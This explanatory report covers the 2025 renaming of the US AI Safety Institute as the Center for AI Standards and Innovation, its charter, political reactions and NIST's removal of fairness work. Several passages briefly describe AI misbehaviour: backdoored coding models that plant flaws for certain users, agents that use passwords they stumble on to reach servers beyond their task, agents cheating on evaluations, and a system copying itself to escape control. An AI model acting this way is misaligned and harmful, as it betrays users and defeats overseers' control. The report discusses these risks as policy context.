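# The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

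## The US AI Safety Institute before June 2025

On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. The Institute was a small office, about a year and a half old, whose staff tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on developing and using them safely. In autumn 2026 the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). How much the 2025 renaming changed depends partly on what the Institute did before it, what authority it had, and how secure its position was after President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

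### The parent agency

The Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress founded NIST in 1901 because, according to NIST (2009), American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany, which was holding back American industry. NIST began as a physics laboratory that kept the national standards for weights and measures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), its later work included a standard for DNA profiling and a system for closed captions on television, and by the end of 2024 it had 3,400 employees and about as many guest researchers, students and postdocs.

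An archived NIST page describes NIST as a "non-regulatory federal agency". Unlike the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the American market, it has no power to block any product. IEEE's *NIST*, a short profile from the engineers' association, adds that the agency does not enforce standards on a mandatory basis. NIST produces measurements and test methods and contributes to voluntary standards, which are technical specifications that industry and other parties agree on and that no law requires anyone to follow. Companies often follow them anyway, because their customers ask for it or because it is easier than inventing their own method.

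NIST's work on AI goes back to at least the 1990s, when it published on information retrieval (in 1993) and worked on speech recognition. It also studied bias in facial recognition long before the technology reached smartphones. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, which NIST (2024) presented as "a voluntary resource" for organizations that build or use them. The agency therefore had expertise in measuring AI systems but no power to block their sale.

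### How the Institute came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023. The same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that, at his direction, it would establish the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The department timed the announcement to coincide with the AI Safety Summit in Britain, whose government was setting up its own institute. In February 2024 NIST (2024) reported the appointment of the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised on economic policy at the White House. No statute established the Institute. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that because an administrative decision inside one agency had created the Institute, another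 could narrow its work or end it. The group also criticized the Institute's funding. The United States had announced only $10 million for it for the 2024 fiscal year, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for theirs.

### What the Institute did

Its work was of three kinds: evaluating models, writing guidance and convening outside groups.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. To test whether a model could help someone break into computers, for example, testers might set up an isolated machine running a program with a known flaw, and put a short string of text in a file that can be read only by exploiting the flaw. They let the model type commands on the machine, run the exercise fifty times, and count the runs in which it retrieves the string. If last year's model succeeded five times and the new one succeeds thirty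 times, this suggests that models are getting better at the task, but it does not show whether the new model could get through a real company's defences. A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor instructions or too few tools.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by outsiders before a developer releases a model. It leaves the developer time to add safeguards or postpone the release, and it gives the people who defend computer networks some warning. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Before release only the developer has the model, so an agency without regulatory powers has to ask for access.

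Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives the government access to its models although no law requires it to. For example, a company that plans to release a model in eight weeks might give the Institute's staff access to the unreleased model, perhaps with some safeguards switched off so that they can see what the model can do without them. The staff test the model and send the company their findings. The company may then change the model, delay its release, or release it as planned. The Institute learns about the model and can try to persuade the company, but it cannot block the release.

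Such an arrangement can take the form of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party under a 1986 law. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The law protects the trade secrets that a partner brings in and allows the laboratory to keep some results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. If the Institute tested a company's model under a CRADA, the company would provide the model and engineers who know it, and the Institute would provide testers and test environments. Signing is voluntary, but once a company has signed, the terms can bind it like those of other contracts. The Institute had access agreements of some kind with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024. Dastin, reporting for Reuters,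 counted them among the main results of Kelly's year as director.

The guidance was meant to pass on the lessons of testing to developers who would never deal with the Institute directly. Commerce's founding announcement promised standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content. Kelly still emphasized authentication in March 2024, when, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she spoke of watermarks that would help people tell synthetic material from real. A strategy followed in May 2024. According to the Department of Commerce, it rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The first principle is as much a political claim as a technical one, and it is the one the next administration valued least.

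The Institute convened outside groups mainly through the consortium, made up of companies, universities and nonprofits that worked with NIST on AI under terms NIST would rewrite in 2025. Its members included Stanford and Meta, and the Department of Commerce put the total at about 280 in its review of the first year. The Institute was also supposed to coordinate with similar bodies in allied countries, starting with the British one, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

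By December 2024 this work had support from both parties and from the industry. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were asking Congress to fund the Institute and make it permanent, Bloomberg Government reported, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds thought NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to deliver technical services to the rest of government. But Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the committee that handles such bills, was a vocal critic of Biden's order. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, wrote that many Republicans disliked the AI safety movement because they took it for a progressive cause or a cover for censorship, but that a Republican administration might find it politically easier than a Democratic one to do focused work on major AI risks.

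### January to May 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked actions and gives no reason specific to AI. The immediate effect was on companies developing certain very large models, which Biden's order had required to report to the government on how they trained and tested them. The order had imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that the requirement lapsed with the order.

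Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that revoking Biden's order had not undone the Institute's creation. This was presumably because Commerce had set up the Institute to support the order through a separate decision, which nobody had reversed. Congress had not protected the Institute by statute, but its existence did not depend on the text of the order either. Voluntary agreements also became more important after the revocation, because the order's reporting rule no longer obliged developers to tell the government about models in training.

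Three reviews now put the Institute's mandate in doubt. Order 14148 required the president's domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. It also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Axios (2025) reported that one of those memoranda had made the Institute the government's "primary" point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release.

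The third review came three days later with the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to preserve and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The order gave three aims for this policy: national security, a competitive economy and human wellbeing. It called for an action plan within 180 days. It also required officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that might be inconsistent with the new policy or stand in its way, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the Institute. The second could be read as a threat to it, since an office with "safety" in its name might seem an obstacle to dominance, or as support for it, since testing models for dangerous capabilities served national security, one of the order's stated aims.

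Kelly stepped down as the Institute's director on 5 February, writing on LinkedIn that she was confident its future was bright. Reporting her departure, Dastin noted that nobody outside the administration knew the administration's plans for the Institute. NIST also had no permanent director, because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body.

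The AI Action Summit took place in Paris days later. It was the successor to the 2023 British summit at which the United States had introduced the Institute. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included no Institute staff. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, said that the administration had cancelled their trips along with those of other officials from Commerce and Homeland Security, and had sent advisers from the White House science office instead. Because the cancellations covered two departments, they are weak evidence of hostility to the Institute itself. But they kept the Institute, which had a mandate to work with its foreign counterparts, out of the main gathering on its subject. Vance called for less regulation of AI in his speech, and the United States declined to sign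 the closing declaration. Britain also declined, and within days it renamed its own institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security" and dropping work on bias and disinformation.

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people and described the Institute as "gutted". The plan targeted employees on probation, which in the federal service usually covers the first year in a job. The Institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that up to roughly 500 people could be dismissed, but said that officials had not settled the final number. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI was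 likely to trigger nuclear or biological risks.

The cut that followed was much smaller. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked on the CHIPS programme of semiconductor subsidies. Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. A week earlier, its sources had said that everyone at the Institute had technical expertise. If both reports are right, the Institute lost nobody in that round. The same sources said that the Institute was still working on the national security risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

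There is no record of why the administration held back. Several Republican senators had objected to deep cuts at NIST, according to the same reporting, and the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised the agency at his confirmation hearing. He called for a "light-touch model" for AI, similar to the one for cybersecurity, in which the United States sets standards and the rest of the world adopts them. His remarks left room for a body that wrote standards and tested models, but he did not say whether it had to be the AI Safety Institute.

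Congress could have settled the Institute's status by law but did not. Cruz had blocked a bipartisan bill to authorize the Institute in 2024, and his spokesman now called it the product of an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". Todd Young, the bill's Republican sponsor, was willing to rename the Institute if that would win votes, but he held the bill back until he knew what the administration wanted. In February, Jay Obernolte promised to reintroduce his own version in the House (Baksh 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). Brookings urged Congress to take up that bill quickly and give the agency permanent standing and adequate funds. The legislators were waiting for the White House, which had given itself until July to write its action plan. More than a year later, Obernolte was still preparing legislation, according to MeriTalk.

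In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that a decision was days away. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said that it left the Institute with largely the same responsibilities, including its international ones. But the draft could still change, and the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, so the Institute might have less money for the same work. On 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name from the one in the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

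## The June 2025 statement and the new charter

On 29 May 2025, Axios reported the new name as the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, citing two people familiar with the matter. Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. He did not explain the change, and because the draft is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the tasks changed too. The word "Standards" was consistent with his confirmation hearing testimony, in which he called the worldwide use of American standards "very important for America" (Fortune, 2025).

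### The statement of 3 June

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), about a page long, announces Lutnick's "plans to reform" the Institute and describes the new Center in its full title as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The stated purpose is to use Commerce's scientific expertise to understand what fast-developing AI systems can do and to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in both American and foreign systems. The statement then quotes Lutnick complaining of censorship and regulation, and lists six tasks. Under the statement, the Center stays inside NIST and works with other parts of Commerce, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

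The list has served as the Center's charter ever since. In 2026, the web page of the renamed body, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lists the same six tasks, with "AI" changed to "SI".

On the evening of the announcement, Lutnick told a black-tie gala in Washington that people would go to the Center voluntarily "to drive analysis and standards", according to the host's account, Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which took its quotations from Deadline, reports that he said companies would want such a place because they would want to know whether somebody had checked a model. He put the question as "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it". (ETCentric dates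 the gala to 27 May, but the host's page and photographs give 3 June.) So Lutnick still expected the Center to help answer whether a model was safe, even though he had removed "safety" from its name that day.

### The six tasks

Two texts from 2024 set out the Institute's earlier mission. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* describes the May 2024 strategy, in which Lutnick's predecessor gave the Institute three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practices, and to support institutions and coordination in the field. NSM-25, the national security memorandum that Biden's White House issued in October 2024, is more detailed and closer to the 2025 wording. It lists what the Institute should test, for whom and by when.

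This memorandum made the Institute the government's main contact for AI developers, and the new charter keeps that role almost word for word. Lutnick's statement calls the Center industry's "primary point of contact", while the wording in a White House fact sheet published with the memorandum was "primary port of contact".

**Guidelines and standards.** The Center is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving "the security of AI systems", and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The Institute already had this task, but with a broader scope. Under the 2024 memorandum, it was to provide guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", including the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people. The new charter keeps "security" and drops the other two terms.

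For a bank with a chatbot on its website, a security guideline would cover how to stop customers from tricking the chatbot into disclosing other people's balances. A safety guideline could also cover the chatbot talking an indebted customer into another loan, with no attacker involved. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and NIST could treat many safety issues as "security" if it wanted to. The partners also changed. Raimondo had promised close work with industry, civil society and international partners, whereas the 2025 list includes companies, evaluators and federal agencies but no civil society groups.

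The government's access to frontier models depends mostly on the Center's testing work. The Center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security. The memorandum had directed Commerce to build a lasting capability to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing of frontier AI models". In both documents, companies take part voluntarily, the tests are unclassified, and this office leads them. Both also list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in the same order.

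The core of the task therefore survived, but several specifics did not. The 2025 text does not include the words "pre-deployment" or "frontier". It also omits Biden's requirement that the Institute seek, within 180 days and if companies cooperated, voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum had also required the Institute to send its feedback to the developers, and to report to the president at least once a year on its findings and on whether the developers' countermeasures worked. Lutnick's list has no deadline, minimum number of models or reporting requirement.

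The charter does not require pre-deployment testing, but it leaves room for it and was probably written with it in mind. Read literally, it lets the Center fulfil this task by testing only models already on sale, but the Center would hardly need agreements with developers for that, since anyone can pay for access to a public model. The instruction to sign agreements makes most sense if the Center is to get something the public cannot, such as an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off.

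The Center is to assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how far foreign systems are spreading, and "the state of international AI competition". Most of this is new. Under the memorandum, the Institute already had to measure general ability with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning, but the purpose was to detect abilities that might matter for national security or public safety. Finding out how many American start-ups build their products on a Chinese model is closer to market research, and neither of the 2024 texts included it among the Institute's tasks.

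**Threats from adversaries' systems.** This task is also new. It covers security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could arise when people use an adversary's AI, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in certain circumstances. For example, a coding model might write secure software unless the user mentions a particular defence contractor, in which case it leaves a flaw that an intruder can exploit. Foreign influence concerns what a model says, such as answering questions about Taiwan the way a foreign government would like. The charter assigns the Center to assess such content only in adversaries' systems. It neither defines "adversary" nor names a country, though NIST's published assessments of foreign models have covered Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

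The Center is to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The Institute had the same task, but Biden's memorandum also placed duties on other agencies. It ordered the National Security Agency to build classified tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks, the Department of Energy to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and every agency that tested AI systems to share its results with the Institute within 30 days. A president can give such orders to several departments, but a commerce secretary can direct only his own, so the 2025 version puts no duty on the other agencies.

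The Center kept the Institute's role of representing the United States abroad, but the purpose changed. In May 2024 Raimondo announced that the Institute would help launch a network of similar bodies from allied countries, building on its existing ties with the institutes in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office. She wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". Under Lutnick, the Center is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* interpreted this as the administration extending its hands-off approach to regulation worldwide. The new charter no longer includes scientific cooperation with the allied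 institutes, though it does not forbid it. The Center would also have to find ways to oppose foreign rules with a staff hired to test models.

### "Demonstrable risks"

The second sentence of the testing task tells the Center to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" in its evaluations. The word "demonstrable" does not appear in the corresponding passage of the 2024 memorandum. Together, the task's first two sentences require that the evaluation be unclassified, that the capability bear on national security, and that the risk be demonstrable.

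Commerce did not define "demonstrable". A demonstrable risk could be one that has already caused harm somewhere, or one where testers have shown in an experiment that a model has an ability that could lead to harm. The department's own examples fit the second reading better. They include biosecurity, although in June 2025 there was no publicly known case of anyone starting an epidemic with the help of an AI model. The charter also refers to capabilities that "may pose" risks, which would be an odd phrase if the harm had to come first.

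How much the filters exclude is easier to see with particular risks.

A model's help with cyberattacks meets all three criteria, since testers can measure it on an isolated machine without using any secrets. But the Center's testing is unclassified, so it cannot use secret weaknesses in a particular power company's network to test whether a model could break in. The 2024 memorandum left classified work of this kind to the National Security Agency.

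Help with pathogens can also be demonstrated, though less directly. Letting a model guide someone through making a dangerous virus would be irresponsible, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or practical work with a harmless organism. A model that answers as well as an experienced virologist has the knowledge, but an untrained person might still be unable to produce a weapon with its answers, since that also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. Some information that would make the tests more realistic, such as where real weapons programmes got stuck, is probably secret. Biden's memorandum had therefore ordered the Institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to plan classified tests of chemical and biological risks.

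The case of agents acting without authorization is less clear. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by typing commands on a computer. An agent asked to repair a program in one folder might find a password in another and use it to log in to a server that nobody had mentioned. Testers can stage this situation repeatedly and count how often it happens, so the risk is demonstrable, and incidents in 2026 left little doubt that agents also do such things outside tests. Whether the risk bears on national security depends on what the agent reaches, since breaking into a hospital network or a defence contractor is a national security problem and deleting a user's photos is not.

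The charter does not name this risk, and the omission was probably deliberate. The 2024 memorandum had listed "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". Lutnick's list has only the first three, leaving out system autonomy. The memorandum had also directed the Institute to test whether frontier models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The nearest phrase in the 2025 text, "covert, malicious behavior", appears only in the task on adversaries' systems. This may suggest that the department wanted the Center to look for misbehavior only in foreign models.

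The charter's wording counts against that inference, because "such as" makes the three named risks examples and "focus on" sets a priority without forbidding anything else. The charter also includes a task on measuring security, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a security problem for whoever runs it. The Center's web page features its research post on misbehaving agents, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". The charter therefore permits such work, but a director who wanted to stop it could point out that the charter does not require it.

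Biased hiring advice is the easiest of the four to demonstrate. Testers can give a model the same application a thousand times, change only the applicant's name, and compare how often the model recommends an interview. The test requires no classified information, dangerous materials or guesswork about what a malicious user might do. Biased hiring advice still does not qualify, because unfair treatment of job applicants is not a national security risk in the ordinary sense. By contrast, Biden's memorandum said that voluntary testing should also address, where appropriate, risks to civil rights such as "discrimination and bias".

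In these four cases, any exclusion comes from the national-security filter, not from the word "demonstrable." The word may matter more for long-term scenarios, such as a future system that escapes human control. Testers cannot stage that event, so they can only test for abilities that would contribute to it, such as the system's ability to copy itself to another computer. A sceptical official could object that such tests demonstrate the ability and not the risk, but the same objection applies to pathogens, which the charter names as a demonstrable risk.

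### Lutnick's argument and the first reactions

Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" and that the Center would ensure their systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He seems to have meant that Biden's officials had presented rules about content and company conduct as security measures, that these rules had held developers back, and that the Center would drop them and keep the real security work.

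The first part has some merit. A national security memorandum had asked for tests on discrimination and bias, which most people would not consider security matters. But the same sentence listed freedom of expression among the rights to protect, and the tests were voluntary. The Institute could not censor or block a model, and by 3 June it had no binding standards for Lutnick to lift. Biden's reporting rule for developers had already lapsed. In May, as ETCentric noted, Commerce had also rescinded his restrictions on exporting AI chips, which did bind companies but were not the Institute's rules.

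In a Biden-era speech, the Department of Commerce had taken a stronger position: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." No law gave the Institute the power to enforce that. Still, a developer who heard it could reasonably have worried that voluntary testing would become a licensing requirement. Lutnick's promise not to regulate is a better answer to that worry than to anything the Institute had done.

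The next day, Paulo Carvao, a former IBM executive at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both that standards would not limit innovators and that the Center would hold their systems to standards (Carvao, 2025). The two promises would be consistent if "these standards" meant Biden's rules and "our" standards meant the new ones, but he did not explain in the statement how they differ.

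Carvao's first verdict was otherwise fairly favourable. He welcomed the emphasis on standards and on work with industry, and thought the Center well placed for a role in AI diplomacy. But he wondered whether security alone would be enough, since he took security to cover technical and operational matters, while safety can extend to AI's effects on society. He also saw the influence of OpenAI, which in March had asked the White House to reimagine the Institute as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government". That request is weaker evidence of influence than its timing suggests, because the Institute had been the industry's designated contact since October 2024 and OpenAI was asking to expand that role.

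A month later he was more critical. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. They had analysed the 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy. Nearly 94% of the civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of the submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with few restrictions. These figures show that the administration's priorities were far from those of the civil society groups that wrote in. However, the commenters were not a representative sample of the public, and their comments concerned the strategy as a whole, so the figures are not evidence of what the Center would do with its charter.

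Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technologies, welcomed the same text. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported for the group that its president, Brad Carson, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the tasks on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. The group had its own reasons to stress continuity, since it wanted Congress to protect the Institute and had little to gain from saying that it had lost its purpose. In July 2024 the group had helped organize a letter in which 50 groups asked the Senate to give the Institute a basis in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), another organizer.

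The Congressional Research Service, which advises both parties, was more cautious, writing in a report dated the day after the announcement that the federal focus on AI safety "appears to be shifting toward security concerns". The host of Lutnick's gala, by contrast, wrote that Trump was closing the Institute. The charter supports Carson's view on testing, where its wording comes almost directly from Biden's memorandum, but it supports the critics' view on the Institute's wider interests and international purpose. It does not show how the Center would divide its staff's time between the old tasks and the new ones.

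### A statement without a statute

Carvao and Carson did agree that Congress should now act. Carvao wanted it to authorize and fund the Center permanently and to write its mission into law. Carson wanted it to make sure the Center had enough resources and authority.

The charter is a statement by Lutnick, a member of the cabinet, not an act of Congress or an executive order, although it describes him as acting under the president's direction. A week later, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, still used the phrase "plans to reform" in slides for the agency's outside advisory committee (NIST, 2025). The Center can operate without its own law because NIST has general legal authority for its work, and the secretary can decide which NIST office does what. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, lists that authority under Title 15 of the US Code.

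The Commerce Secretary can change the Center's name or tasks without asking Congress, and both changed again in 2026. Developers can still refuse to sign agreements with the Center. No law requires the Center to carry out its six tasks, so a court would be unlikely to intervene if it neglected one. The statement also could not repeal a presidential memorandum. NSM-25's instructions, including those on testing before release and on system autonomy, therefore remained formally in effect alongside Lutnick's shorter list until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The instructions may have had little effect in the meantime, because an administration that dislikes its predecessor's memorandum can choose not to enforce it.

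In July 2025, the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, gave the Center some of the presidential backing that a secretary's statement lacked. According to NIST, the plan assigned the Center to collaborate with leading American developers. Slides by NIST (2026) list further assignments that seem to come from the plan, including meetings at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations. The plan was still a policy document, which Trump or a successor could replace as easily as Trump had replaced Biden's.

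Congress can appropriate money for an office without authorizing it, which would take a law that establishes the office or sets its duties. Roll Call (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for the 2026 fiscal year, the same figure the United States had announced for the Institute two years earlier. Axios had written in May 2025 that the resources the administration put into NIST would be a key sign of how much it valued this work. By that measure, the renaming had brought neither a large cut nor an increase, although "up to" means the Center could receive less.

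Several members of Congress tried in 2026 to establish the Center in law. In February, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill that would authorize it to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). A draft called the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. Obernolte's bill got further, winning unanimous approval from the House Science Committee in June. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the Center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a larger sum. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would also allow the commerce secretary to study whether the Center should leave NIST and become a separate agency within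 the Commerce Department.

A law of this kind would make it harder for a secretary to abolish or redirect the Center. It would not necessarily give the Center power over developers, because the Senate bill and the Great American AI Act both describe its standards or guidelines as voluntary. In July 2026, after the committee's vote, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still found that the Center had the right expertise but "lacks money, authority and influence".

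## The removal of fairness and content-harm work

Lutnick's charter has no task on fairness, a subject NIST had begun removing three months before he announced the charter. In March 2025, Wired and other outlets reported that NIST had revised its agreement for members of the consortium, dropping references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asking members to work on reducing "ideological bias".

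Fairness usually means that a system treats comparable people alike. A bank's model is unfair if it rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from another when their finances are the same. "Ideological bias" has no settled definition. The phrase comes from Trump's Executive Order 14179, reprinted in the U.S. Code, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that this directive had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners, which fits the March reports.

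### The old and new terms

Members join the consortium by signing a CRADA, and NIST provides the template to qualifying applicants. NIST has also published what it expects of members, which can be compared with the press reports. The original list is in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a NIST notice in the Federal Register. A later list is on NIST's application page, which was updated on 20 October 2026.

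| | NIST, November 2023 | NIST, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the shared measurements should promote | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |
| How NIST describes the work | "open and transparent", a hub for measuring "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" | a hub for measuring "super intelligence" |
| What members' models and data should support | "safe and trustworthy" systems, through the AI Risk Management Framework | "super intelligence systems development" |
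| Expertise on this list only | safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, human-AI teaming and interaction, socio-technical methods | security vulnerabilities |

Ten of the original seventeen fields of expertise are on both lists, including data documentation, explainability and workforce skills. The other seven are gone, including all three named in the press reports. The lists do not show when NIST removed them, but they make the reports credible.

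Some of the removed terms may only have been renamed. Red teaming, for example, means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which overlaps with much of "security vulnerabilities". Nothing on the new list replaces fairness, or the socio-technical methods researchers use to study how a system affects the people around it. A fairness specialist could still apply under testing and evaluation, which remains on the list, but NIST no longer asks for fairness expertise by name.

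An intermediate version of the wording appears in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), which NIST updated two days after the renaming. There NIST wrote that the consortium's work would lead to "effective and reliable AI systems", whereas the 2023 notice used "safe and trustworthy". A few lines earlier, NIST still described the aim as a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". Whoever edited the text seems to have replaced some phrases and overlooked others.

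NIST had to revise the agreement anyway, because it had founded the consortium to support Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The successor notice, NIST (2026), instead cites a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's own order and the AI Action Plan. But the revocation did not require NIST to remove fairness from a list of useful skills, so NIST chose to do so. The request about ideological bias is harder to trace, because the phrase does not appear on the application page or in NIST's announcement of the consortium's new name.

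The new terms had limited practical effect. A CRADA brings no federal money, so a university that studied biased hiring software kept its grants when the wording changed, but it lost a reason to bring that work to NIST and a place to share it with companies that build the software.

### From safety consortium to AI consortium

The consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year after the Institute was renamed. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as the first news of the group in some time. The consortium had grown from about 200 members at its launch to about 280, but NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

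The announcement quotes Craig Burkhardt, by then NIST's deputy director, in words that closely follow a sentence in the 2023 notice. That sentence gave four reasons for expanding NIST's work on measuring AI: managing the technology's broad risks, helping to protect "the public and our planet", reducing market uncertainty and encouraging innovation. Burkhardt's version kept only the goal of encouraging innovation.

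The work itself changed less than the language. When the consortium began, the Department of Commerce listed its priorities as guidelines for red teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. (A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognize AI-generated content.) In 2026 NIST set up six task groups:

- The first group drafts standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements. NIST calls these "zero drafts" because it hands them to the private bodies that write the final standards.
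- The annotation group helps to build tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA.
- A third group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- A group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services.
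- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The last group, on chemical and biological security, is a restart of one from the old consortium.

Evaluation and risk assessment therefore continued, as did part of the old security work. Watermarking has no group of its own, but NIST's notice also names subjects for later work. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among them, along with healthcare, agriculture, and law enforcement and forensic science, but not fairness. Content authentication may have survived because courts and police need to know whether a recording is genuine.

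BENGAL's survival is surprising because its remit includes both bias and misinformation. But its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. An analyst who has a model summarize foreign news reports needs to know whether it invents details or repeats one government's claims as fact. This research is useful, and some of it may help other users, but it would not show whether a landlord's screening software rejects tenants unfairly, because the project does not study tenant screening.

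NIST's statements don't make clear how much of the earlier work it meant to keep. In May it promised to continue "some" of it. In July, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that "much" of it would continue and that it expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium in public only by using a fixed text about promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST warns that it will act against members who go further, and asks those planning an opinion article to submit the draft for clearance. The text includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse products, so one aim is presumably to stop companies from using their membership as advertising. The rule also means that a university could not freely explain, as a member, what had happened to its work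 on fairness.

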